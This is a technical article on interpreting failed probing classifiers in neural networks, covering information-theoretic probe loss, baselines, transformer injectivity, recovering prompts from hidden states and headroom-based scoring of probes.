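# What a failed probe shows about a neural network's representations

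## Probes, scores and what counts as failure

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the internal vectors of a trained neural network. The property is usually something people can label, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the name to Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the layers of a network in 2017.

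When a probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the vectors carry information about the property. A probe that predicts badly is harder to interpret. The vectors may lack the information, or they may hold it in a form that this classifier cannot extract. The experimenter may also have given the probe too few examples or attached it to the wrong part of the network. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how a probing experiment works and what its score measures.

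### The probing procedure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, illustrate the task with two sentences, "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The probe has to tag "love" as a noun or a verb. It is a noun in both sentences, but a reader needs the neighbouring words to tell, because "love" can also be a verb in English. "Love" is the subject of the first sentence and the direct object of the second, while "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second.

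Suppose the network is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of the probing literature studies. BERT starts with a stored vector for each word, called its embedding. A stack of layers then recomputes the vectors, and each layer adds to the vector at each position some of the content of the vectors at other positions. The representation of "love" at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs at that word's position, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. It depends on the sentence and on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

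The experimenter freezes those weights, runs a large set of sentences through the model, and stores each word's vector at one layer with its label, noun or verb. The probe trains on most of these pairs, adjusting only its own parameters. It then predicts the labels for the held-out pairs, and its score on them is the result of the experiment. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, trained probes on about 177,000 English words, labelled from a set of 17 part-of-speech tags. They used another 22,000 words to choose which version of the probe to save and 22,000 more for the final test, and they averaged their results over four random starting points.

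Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data, and the labelled data for the probe. A low score reflects this combination, so anyone who attributes it to the representation alone has to rule out the other factors.

### Linear and MLP probes

Write r for a representation. The simplest probe for a two-way tag multiplies each entry of r by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squashes the sum into a probability:

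q(noun | r) = σ(w·r + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is a linear probe. The letter q denotes the probe's estimate of the probability, which may differ from the true probability. With more than two tags, the weights form a matrix W with one row per tag, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, gives the general form as g(Wr + b), where g is softmax for classification and usually leaves the result unchanged for numerical properties. A two-way linear probe divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary between "noun" and "verb".

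An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer of nonlinear units between the vector and the answer:

q(noun | r) = σ(v·ReLU(Ar + c) + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows the probe's decision boundary to bend. An MLP probe also has many more parameters than a linear one. On a vector of 768 entries, a two-way linear probe learns 769 numbers, while an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 40 units learns 30,801.

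Many researchers deliberately use linear probes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains a separate linear probe at every layer to distinguish clean from corrupted contexts, explains that a nonlinear classifier might reach high accuracy with a complicated boundary that corresponds to no single direction among the vectors. Using a linear probe makes success easier to interpret but limits what a failure can show, because the probe tests only whether a property is linearly decodable, and another decoder might still recover it.

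### Present, accessible, used

A representation contains information about a property if some decoder, however complex, can predict the property better with the representation than without it. The information is accessible if a decoder of a specified kind and size can learn to extract it from a specified amount of data. The model uses the information if changing or removing it changes the model's output. People who say a network "encodes" a property often don't distinguish between these three claims, which causes much of the disagreement about failed probes.

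A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical account of when a network's internal states count as representations, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver uses only the information about the streets.

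*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports what may be a case of this in a language model. The experimenters took trials on which the model had chosen the wrong candidate out of about fifty, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one. In one test setting the probe's accuracy was 0.739, about 37 times chance, so a linear decoder could often recover the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. The paper interprets this as support for a "present but not used" account. The evidence for "not used" is indirect, however. A direct test would alter the information in the final-layer vector and check whether the output changed.

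*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a proxy for accessibility, and separates it from causal use. A failed probe also bears most directly on accessibility. If information is absent from a vector, the later layers cannot get it from that vector. But the later layers of a large network form a big nonlinear decoder, which may be able to read information that a probe with 769 parameters cannot.

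### What the loss measures

To say how much a probe has missed, one needs a unit. Information theory supplies the bit, and a few definitions.

The entropy of the tag, H(T), is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over the possible tags.

If nouns and verbs are equally common in the data, H(T) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A lopsided tag has less, since a guess at the common value is usually right. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The difference between them is the mutual information:

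I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The mutual information between the vectors and the tags ranges from zero, when the vectors don't change the tag probabilities, to H(T), the entropy of the tags, when every vector determines its tag. Suppose two tags are equally likely, and each vector raises the probability of one of them to 89%. The uncertainty falls from one bit to about half a bit, so the mutual information is about half a bit.

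Both conditional quantities depend on p(t | r), the true probability of each tag given each vector, which nobody knows. The experimenter has only the probe's estimate, q(t | r), and scores it by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q for the correct tags. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 for "love" in "love is blind", the score for that word is 0.15 bits. The score is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. Training a probe normally minimizes this average, and its value on held-out data is the probe's loss.

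A short piece of algebra connects the loss to the mutual information. For any vector and tag,

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)].

Now average both sides over the true distribution of vectors and tags. The left side becomes the loss. The first term on the right becomes H(T | R). The second becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between p and q: the extra cost, in bits, of predicting with the probe's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe matches the true probabilities. Pimentel and colleagues derive the relation in this form. Replacing H(T | R) with H(T) − I(T;R) gives the version that Zhu and Rudzicz write out:

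loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + average KL divergence.

The entropy of the tag is the same for every probe and representation, so a low loss requires high mutual information, a probe close to the true probabilities, or both. Zhu and Rudzicz point out these two sources of a good score. Likewise, a bad score may arise because the representation holds little information about the tag or because the probe approximates the true probabilities poorly, and the loss measures only the sum of these two effects.

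For the balanced noun–verb tag, H(T) = 1 bit. If a probe's held-out loss is 0.9 bits, rearranging the identity gives I(T;R) = 0.1 + average KL. That loss is equally consistent with the representation holding any amount of information about the tag from 0.1 bits to 1 bit. If the probe is as good as any decoder could be, the KL term is zero and the representation holds 0.1 bits. If every vector determines its tag, the representation holds the full bit, the KL term is 0.9, and the probe extracted a tenth of the available information.

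| Held-out loss (bits) | Least possible I(T;R) | Greatest possible I(T;R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

The right-hand column is the same in every row because its value comes from the entropy of the tag, not from the probe. A score gives a lower bound on the information but no upper bound. The probe in the last row does worse than it would by ignoring the vectors, which happens when a probe makes confident mistakes. Its KL term must be at least 0.2 bits, but its score establishes nothing about the representation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which restates the decomposition, notes that in practice, restricting the predictor may hide information that is present but difficult to extract.

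The lower bound is only an estimate, because the identity holds for averages over the whole distribution, while an experiment averages over a finite test set. Pimentel and colleagues note that the approximation becomes exact only as the number of examples grows without limit. A measured gain of 0.1 bits on a few hundred words may result from which words happened to be in the test set.

### What accuracy hides

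Most probing studies report accuracy, the share of correct guesses, but accuracy can miss a gain that shows up in the loss. Suppose that 50 words in a sample of 1,000 carry a certain tag. The representation distinguishes a group of 100 words, 40 of which carry the tag, and the other 10 tagged words are scattered among the remaining 900. The probability of the tag is then 40% for a word in the first group and about 1.1% for a word in the second, compared with 5% for the whole sample.

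A probe that has learned all this perfectly should still answer "no" every time, because the probability never passes one half. It is then right on 950 words out of 1,000, the same as a probe that has learned nothing and always answers "no". If the first probe answered "yes" for the group of 100, it would gain 40 correct answers and lose 60, and its accuracy would drop to 93%. Judged by accuracy, the probe has failed, and no improvement in the classifier could raise its score.

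The result is different when measured in bits. The tag's entropy is about 0.29 bits at the start. Afterwards it is 0.97 bits for each word in the uncertain tenth and 0.09 for each of the rest, an average of about 0.18. The probe therefore removes about 0.11 bits, more than a third of the original uncertainty.

Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns an error rate into a bound on information, shows how much is lost by scoring a probe on accuracy alone. For a two-way tag T, it guarantees at least H(T) − h(e) bits of information about the tag, where H(T) is the tag's entropy, e is the error rate and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If the tag applies to 5% of cases and the error rate is also 5%, the two terms are equal and the guarantee is zero. The bound is higher when accuracy is well above the base rate. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* applies the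 same inequality to its probe's accuracy of 0.739 and gets about 2.32 nats, or 3.3 bits. It treats the figure as a rough proxy because selecting only the trials with wrong answers may have changed the entropy of the correct answers.

Loss can also mislead. Suppose a probe for the balanced noun–verb tag is right 90% of the time but always 99.99% confident. Each mistake adds over 13 bits of loss, so its average loss is about 1.3 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by giving each tag a probability of 50%. The probe fails completely by this measure, even though its accuracy guarantees at least 0.53 bits of mutual information, again by Fano's inequality. The probe is overconfident, and simply rescaling its probabilities would fix much of the problem. If a study reports a null result for only accuracy or only loss, the other measure might still have shown something.

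It is less clear how often accuracy and loss disagree in practice, but Zhu and Rudzicz give some indication. They trained probes under more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and compared each probe with a control in which either the labels or the vectors were random. They measured the gap between probe and control in both accuracy and cross-entropy, and the rank correlations between the two measurements ran from about 0.06 to 0.18. Zhu and Rudzicz use these correlations as baselines for a different comparison and consider them strong for that purpose, but they are low enough that we shouldn't assume one measure can replace the other. They don't show that raw accuracy and raw loss disagree to the same degree, because differences from a control add the control's own variation to the probe's.

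### Failure relative to a baseline

A probe's score is high or low only relative to a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If the figure is a percentage accuracy, then on the balanced noun–verb tag the probe has clearly found something, since guessing would score about 50%. On the 5% tag, the same score would be worse than the 95% achieved by always answering "no". A probe therefore fails if its held-out score is no better than a stated baseline, or barely better, and what we can conclude from the failure depends on which baseline was used.

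The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. When probes are scored by loss, the equivalent baseline is H(T), the loss of a probe that outputs the base rates for every vector. Other studies in Belinkov's review train the same probe on simpler vectors, such as fixed word embeddings, or on vectors from a copy of the network with random weights. The random copy is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because even random features capture a good deal that a classifier can decode. Some studies also include an upper limit, such as human performance.

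The comparison with embeddings suits questions about context. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), for example, examines whether language models represent which words in an utterance are prominent. It compares the same probe, with the same training data, on a contextual layer of Qwen3.8 27B and on that model's embedding layer. If the probe does better on the contextual layer, that layer carries information beyond the identity of the word.

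The word "blind" has the same embedding in "love is blind" and in "greed can blind love", so a probe on the embeddings must give both occurrences the same tag and will get at least one of them wrong. It may still score well overall, because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe on a later layer could match that high score and still count as a failure, in the sense that it has recovered nothing from the context. Reporting this as a failure to find parts of speech would be a mistake.

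Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, instead counts a probe as successful when its average test loss falls below some threshold. A set of representations then bears information about a property if and only if one can find a successful probe for that property. One successful probe is enough to show that the information is present, but showing that it is absent requires showing that no successful probe exists, and researchers try only a handful.

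### Two readings of a null result

Early work inferred fairly directly from a low probe score that the information was absent, and Belinkov collects some examples. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018 that low accuracy suggests that the information is not represented in the hidden state. Adi and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion in 2017 from the failure to train a classifier. They then corrected it in a parenthesis, replacing the claim that the property is absent with a claim about accessibility, that it is not encoded in a useful way given how the representation is likely to be used.

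More recent authors disagree about how strong the evidence from a null result is. Yetman holds that if every attempted probe fails, we gain "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information is not there. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, a study of whether probes can detect test questions that have leaked into a model's training data, calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence". He presents this as the consensus in Belinkov's review, and adds that such a result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. Barez and colleagues are also cautious. They say low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and they list inferring absence from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

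The two positions are closer than they look, because Yetman agrees that one probe's failure is poor evidence. He compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, then surely an adult can, but if the child gets stuck, the adult may still succeed. He requires many different probes for strong evidence, and follows Harding in recommending the smallest successful probe from each of several families, which differ in features such as size and number of hidden layers.

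How strongly a run of failed probes suggests that information is absent depends mostly on how the failures are related. Suppose any given probe would miss the information half the time even when it is present. Five failures with independent causes would then have a probability of 1 in 32 if the information were present and would be nearly certain if it were absent, which is considerable evidence of absence. But if all five probes learned from the same training set, and it was too small for any of them, the probability of five failures with the information present is closer to one half, and together they are little more evidence than a single failure. Yetman's condition that all attempted probes fail does not specify how different the attempts must be.

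He also writes that where all probes fail, the network is likely relying on a strategy without representations, such as a look-up table of memorised responses. The null result does not support this inference, because every probe may instead have had a large KL term in the loss identity. Each failed probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and combining several gives only the highest of those bounds, not an upper bound. An upper bound requires other information, such as how the network computed the vector and from what input.

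## Whether the information can be missing

Once its weights are fixed, a network computes its vectors only from the sentence, so a vector cannot hold more information about a property than the sentence does. No number of failed probes could establish this upper bound. It is harder to say whether a vector can hold less information than the sentence.

### The data-processing argument

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that processing a variable cannot add information. If c(R) is anything computed from a representation R alone, then

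I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R)).

Pimentel and colleagues apply this twice. Write S for a sentence and BERT(S) for the list of vectors that BERT computes from it, one per word. The vectors are a function of the sentence, so

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same list of vectors. Each list then belongs to exactly one sentence, and some function BERT⁻¹ maps it back, even if only as an enormous look-up table. Applying the inequality to that function gives

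I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. The vectors for "greed can blind love" hold exactly as much information about the tag of "love" as the four words do. Pimentel and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that every vector is unique across all sentences and positions. Under that assumption, the vector for "love" is enough to identify the sentence, so the same reasoning applies to that vector alone.

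If the assumption holds, a perfect probe measures how well sentences determine their tags, which is a fact about the language, not about BERT. If an imperfect probe fails on a property that the sentence determines, the failure must come from the KL term in the loss, because the representation contains the information.

Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on multilingual BERT with probes on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. If a BERT vector identifies its word, one could use it to look up the fastText vector. The BERT vectors must then hold at least as much information, and a perfect probe would score at least as well on them. But in Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the fastText probe left only 0.23. The BERT probe also did no better than the fastText probe in five of the other ten languages. Pimentel and colleagues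 attribute this to limited training data, which left the BERT probes with the larger KL term. The entropy of the Turkish tags was 3.03 bits, so the fastText score implies that the BERT vectors hold about 2.80 bits or more. The probe trained on those vectors found only 2.67.

All of this depends on different sentences having different vectors, which needs a proof because many computations give the same output for different inputs. For example, layer normalisation, a step in standard transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the output. Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would coincide with probability zero, but a network doesn't draw its vectors at random, so this doesn't rule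 out two sentences sharing a vector.

### Why two prompts rarely share a vector

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most large language models. They proved that, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights, the function from prompts to the final-layer vector at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. The proof requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. It does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

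The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the network's weights θ as the variable. Let r(s;θ) be the last-token vector for prompt s, and define the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A transformer computes with its weights using only sums, products, quotients, exponentials, square roots and smooth activation functions such as GELU. These are all real-analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a convergent power series. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is real-analytic.

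A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set that takes up no volume. For example, suppose a toy network with a single weight θ assigns the vectors θ² and 2θ to two prompts. These are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 2, and a weight drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being either value. Without smoothness, this guarantee can fail. If the toy network used ReLU and assigned max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ), the two vectors would be equal for every negative weight, which is half the real line.

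The last step is to show that h is not zero everywhere, which requires only one set of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token or in length, one can switch off everything except the token and position embeddings and choose those to be different. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position copies information from the first position where they disagree. The collision set for each pair therefore has measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the union of their collision sets also has measure zero, and random initial weights avoid it with probability one.

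Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of moving the weights onto that set, for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, whatever batches of data it uses. One step maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map is real-analytic, and the determinant of its Jacobian, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume locally, is nonzero except on a set of measure zero. Where the determinant is nonzero, the map is locally invertible, so it can stretch and bend a region but cannot flatten it into one with no volume. The weights therefore still have a probability density after each step, and the chance of a collision remains zero.

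von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last-token vector at each layer and to the Adam optimiser, and is explicit about what it leaves out. Gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates both break the argument, and ReLU networks fall outside its formal scope. Since clipping and low precision are common when developers train large models, the theorem describes an idealised version of training. One can also construct collisions by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

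Experiments suggest that ordinary models behave like the idealised ones. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, this gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. These tests still cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. With Gemma's vocabulary, single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs, and the number grows exponentially with prompt length.

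### Recovering the prompt

If only one prompt fits a given set of vectors, it should be possible to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates), which requires a copy of the model and the vectors at every position of some layer. In a left-to-right model, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position, with the tokens already found in place. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

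SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the vectors of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and ten of the prompts were random strings. SIPIT took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while a version that tried candidates in random order took more than an hour. Running an ordinary part-of-speech tagger on the recovered text would decode the tags from the vectors about as well as the tagger reads them from text. If a linear probe failed to find the tags in the same vectors, the information would still be present.

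This is practical because SIPIT uses the vectors at every position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 20-token prompt needs at most about a million trials. The theorem still guarantees that only one prompt matches the last vector alone, but there is then no way to confirm a partly correct guess, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Most probes read one vector at a time, so we can infer less about them from SIPIT's success than it may seem.

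*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how much the recovery depends on the decoder. Słowikowski and Majewski also used final-layer vectors at all positions, from GPT-2 Small, but searched differently. At each position, their method starts with an artificial embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's output is close to the observed vector. It then looks for real tokens whose embeddings are near the artificial one, tests them in the model, and commits to the first that fits.

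On ten-token prompts from a web corpus, a quick setting with 600 steps and 100 candidate tokens recovered 35% of prompts exactly. Recovery rose to 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The samples ranged from 100 to 450 prompts, but the model, layer and kind of text were the same. SIPIT, which checks real tokens during the search, recovered all 100 prompts in the comparison and ran at least 27 times faster. Someone who had tried only the quick setting might have concluded that the vectors had lost most of the prompts.

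Most of the tokens their method got wrong were common function words with a space in front, whose embeddings are close to many others. The correct token was usually among the nearest candidates but wasn't the nearest. Probes also have trouble when representations are close together.

### Vectors that differ too little

Injectivity guarantees that different prompts produce different vectors, but it sets no minimum distance between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair among Nikolaou and colleagues' prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Suppose a linear probe should give a label a probability of 10% for one prompt in that pair and 90% for the other. The probe's weighted sums for the two prompts must then differ by about 4.4. That difference can be at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the prompts' vectors, so the weight vector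 needs a length of at least about 4,400 in the first layer but only about 7 in the last. Training rarely finds a weight vector of length 4,400, and the usual penalties on large weights discourage it.

Computers also store each entry with a limited number of digits, which the theorem doesn't account for and which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. With finite precision, some prompts must share a vector because there are more possible prompts than vectors. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are already more sequences of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts many times longer. But nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two texts a person might write share a vector.

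Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that if the influence of positional information fades with distance, the last-token vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. They call this representational collapse.

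For example, a single attention head that averages its inputs equally gets 0.9524 from a zero followed by 20 ones, and 0.9545 from a zero followed by 21 ones. The averages differ, as injectivity requires, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, rounds both to 0.9531, and no later computation can recover the difference. A full transformer has many heads and thousands of entries per vector, so it can distinguish much longer sequences, but rounding eventually erases differences there too.

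To motivate the proof, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. By about 300 elements, the model had begun to answer "one". A hint that the answer might not be a one improved its performance considerably, so the wrong answers alone don't show that the vectors had collapsed.

Barbero and colleagues built repetitive sequences to bring out the problem. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled ordinary text and code instead, and found that the smallest distances in GPT-2 rise with prompt length at first and then level off. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss measured how far the vectors move for each token that differs between two prompts. Among the pairs that moved least, that distance shrank as the context grew, although he found no exact collisions at full precision.

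Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and its effect depends on whether one rounds the weights or the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions, and the minimum distances in the final layer even grew. SIPIT still recovered every token of 50 short prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A network with rounded weights is slightly different, but it still computes its vectors with many digits. When von Strauss rounded the vectors themselves, he found no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers, and the stored vectors for those pairs of prompts no longer contain the difference between them.

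Noise removes information more gradually. SIPIT tolerates an error in each vector smaller than half the minimum distance between the vectors of competing tokens. With a larger error, a wrong token may fit better than the right one. Suppose two equally likely prompts have vectors 0.001 apart, and each entry has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best possible decoder then picks the right prompt only 52% of the time, so the noise has removed almost all of the one bit the vectors held about which prompt it was.

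Researchers also often pool vectors, such as by averaging them over a sentence, before they train a probe. The average of the fixed word embeddings in "greed can blind love" is the same as in "love can blind greed", so it contains no information about which noun is the subject. Contextual vectors depend on word order, so their averages will normally differ, but the theorem does not cover averages. Even Pimentel and colleagues did some pooling in their experiments, because BERT splits rare words into pieces and they averaged the pieces' vectors. Pooling does not always destroy much information. Słowikowski and Majewski cite two earlier methods, Vec2Text and GEIA, which train a separate model to reconstruct text from a single pooled embedding, though the reconstructions are typically approximate.

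### Presence without learning

The first half of the injectivity proof covers random weights, before any training. An untrained transformer's vector at the end of "greed can blind love" therefore identifies the whole sentence, and holds as much information about the part of speech of "love" as a trained model's vector does. The untrained network has learned nothing about nouns, and the information is there only because the vector preserves the input.

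The distances seem to be as uninformative about learning as injectivity is. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, his measures of separation, adjusted for the overall size of the vectors, fluctuated within a narrow band with no trend. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result from a model's internal vectors to its output probabilities. So in theory, the probabilities that a random network assigns to its responses also identify the prompt.

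So a failed probe on a trained network does not show that the information is absent and that the network therefore never learned the property. The presence of the information does not show that the network learned the property either, because training can change how accessible the information is and whether the network uses it. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar view and recommend that researchers study how easily information can be extracted.

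### Where information is really absent

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes fail, it is not because the information is missing. This is too strong even in exact arithmetic, because their theorem covers the vector at the end of a prompt, and that vector preserves only what the prompt contained.

In a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, at every layer. The vector at "love" is therefore identical in "love is blind", where the word is a noun, and in "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. If "love" is a noun in three quarters of the sentences that begin with it, no decoder can exceed 75% accuracy on those vectors, whatever its size or amount of training data, and 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the word's part of speech remain.

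Two different sentences now share a vector, which also breaks the stronger assumption of Pimentel and colleagues. Their assumption was about BERT, whose vector at "love" also depends on the words that follow. In the left-to-right model, the information is missing only at that position. The vector at the end of "love is blind" identifies all three words in order, and therefore the part of speech of "love".

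Information can also be absent because the input never contained it. In "I saw her duck", the last word may be a noun or a verb. An annotator who has read the next sentence may label it with confidence, but a model that receives only these four words lacks that context. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors hold at most I(T;S), the information that the sentence S contains about the tag T, which here is less than the entropy of the tag. A probe with less than perfect accuracy may therefore have extracted all the information available.

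### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Recognising this situation requires knowing how well the full input could predict the property. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) turns this into a scale for probe scores. Garg works mostly with numerical properties and measures success by R², the share of a property's variance that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0.

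Let I be the full input and O a restricted part of it, chosen in advance to represent the simple clues that a researcher wants to discount. The ceiling is the best R² that any predictor can reach from the full input, and the floor is the best it can reach from the restricted part:

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

E[Var(T | I)] is the average variance that remains in the property T once the input I is known. It is also the average squared error of the best prediction from I, the conditional mean of T. A probe reads a vector computed from I, so its predictions are also functions of I and cannot have a lower average squared error. This is the data-processing argument again, in terms of variance instead of bits. Garg notes that it applies to both trained and untrained networks.

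The floor works differently. A probe can score below it, but until its score exceeds the floor, it gives no evidence that the vectors contain anything beyond the simple clues. Garg calls the gap between the two the headroom, and reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to perform meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same effect. Each study i reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the estimate's precision. The true effects also vary across studies, with a variance τ² that the model never receives. A good analyst weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed for the logarithm of the sum of these weights. He computed the floor from the sampling variances alone and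 the other reference point from the full input, which also includes the estimates. Because he had generated the data himself, he could compute both by numerical integration, without training a decoder.

He then changed the data so that sampling error, instead of real differences between studies, was the main source of variation. In the largest model, with about 794,000 weights, the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The models' own prediction errors rose by a factor of 12 to 15. One would suspect from these figures alone that the representation had deteriorated.

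| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, which was close to the probe's new score of 0.40. It is harder to tell from noisier studies how much the true effects vary, so even an ideal analyst could no longer predict the property well. On the original data the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78% of the headroom. On the shifted data it recovered (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 82%. A probe for τ² itself showed the same pattern, with its R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 while the ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40.

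Headroom can shrink in two ways. In this experiment, the ceiling fell because the input revealed less about the hidden variable, which Garg calls weak identification. The floor can also rise towards the ceiling, when the property stops depending on the hidden variable and can be predicted from the simple clues alone. A probe may then score very well without providing evidence of anything beyond those clues.

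The experiment explains the fall in the probe's score, but it doesn't show that the models coped well with the shift. Before the shift, their error was within 3% of the error of a reference predictor that was given τ². Afterward, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the predictor's error. Some of this gap was unavoidable, since the models had to infer τ² from weaker evidence, but they may also have used the information in their vectors less effectively. We also don't know whether the fifth of the headroom that the probe missed is absent from the vectors or just hard to extract. The injectivity theorem doesn't apply here, because the inputs are real numbers rather than tokens from a finite vocabulary.

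Experimenters can calculate the exact ceiling only when they know how the data were generated. For real data, they have to estimate it by training a decoder on the full input, and that decoder can fail for the same reasons as a probe. If it does, the estimated ceiling is too low and the probe's share of the headroom looks too large. For published probes of language models, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make the share look smaller.

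A lower bound on the best possible score is easier to estimate than an upper bound, and it can show that a probe failed even without a good upper bound. Garg re-examined a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's vectors for their names. For locations in New York City, a decoder that used only short strings of letters from the names reached an R² of 0.33, probably helped by borough names and street numbers. The published probe on the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.22. If the vector at the end of a name identifies the name, as injectivity implies, then some decoder could have scored at least 0.33 on the same vectors, so the probe missed information that was present.

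## What linear probes miss

A linear probe can fail completely on a property that the vectors determine exactly, even with unlimited data and perfect training. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, under cross-entropy loss, no linear probe does better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector.

### Equal class means

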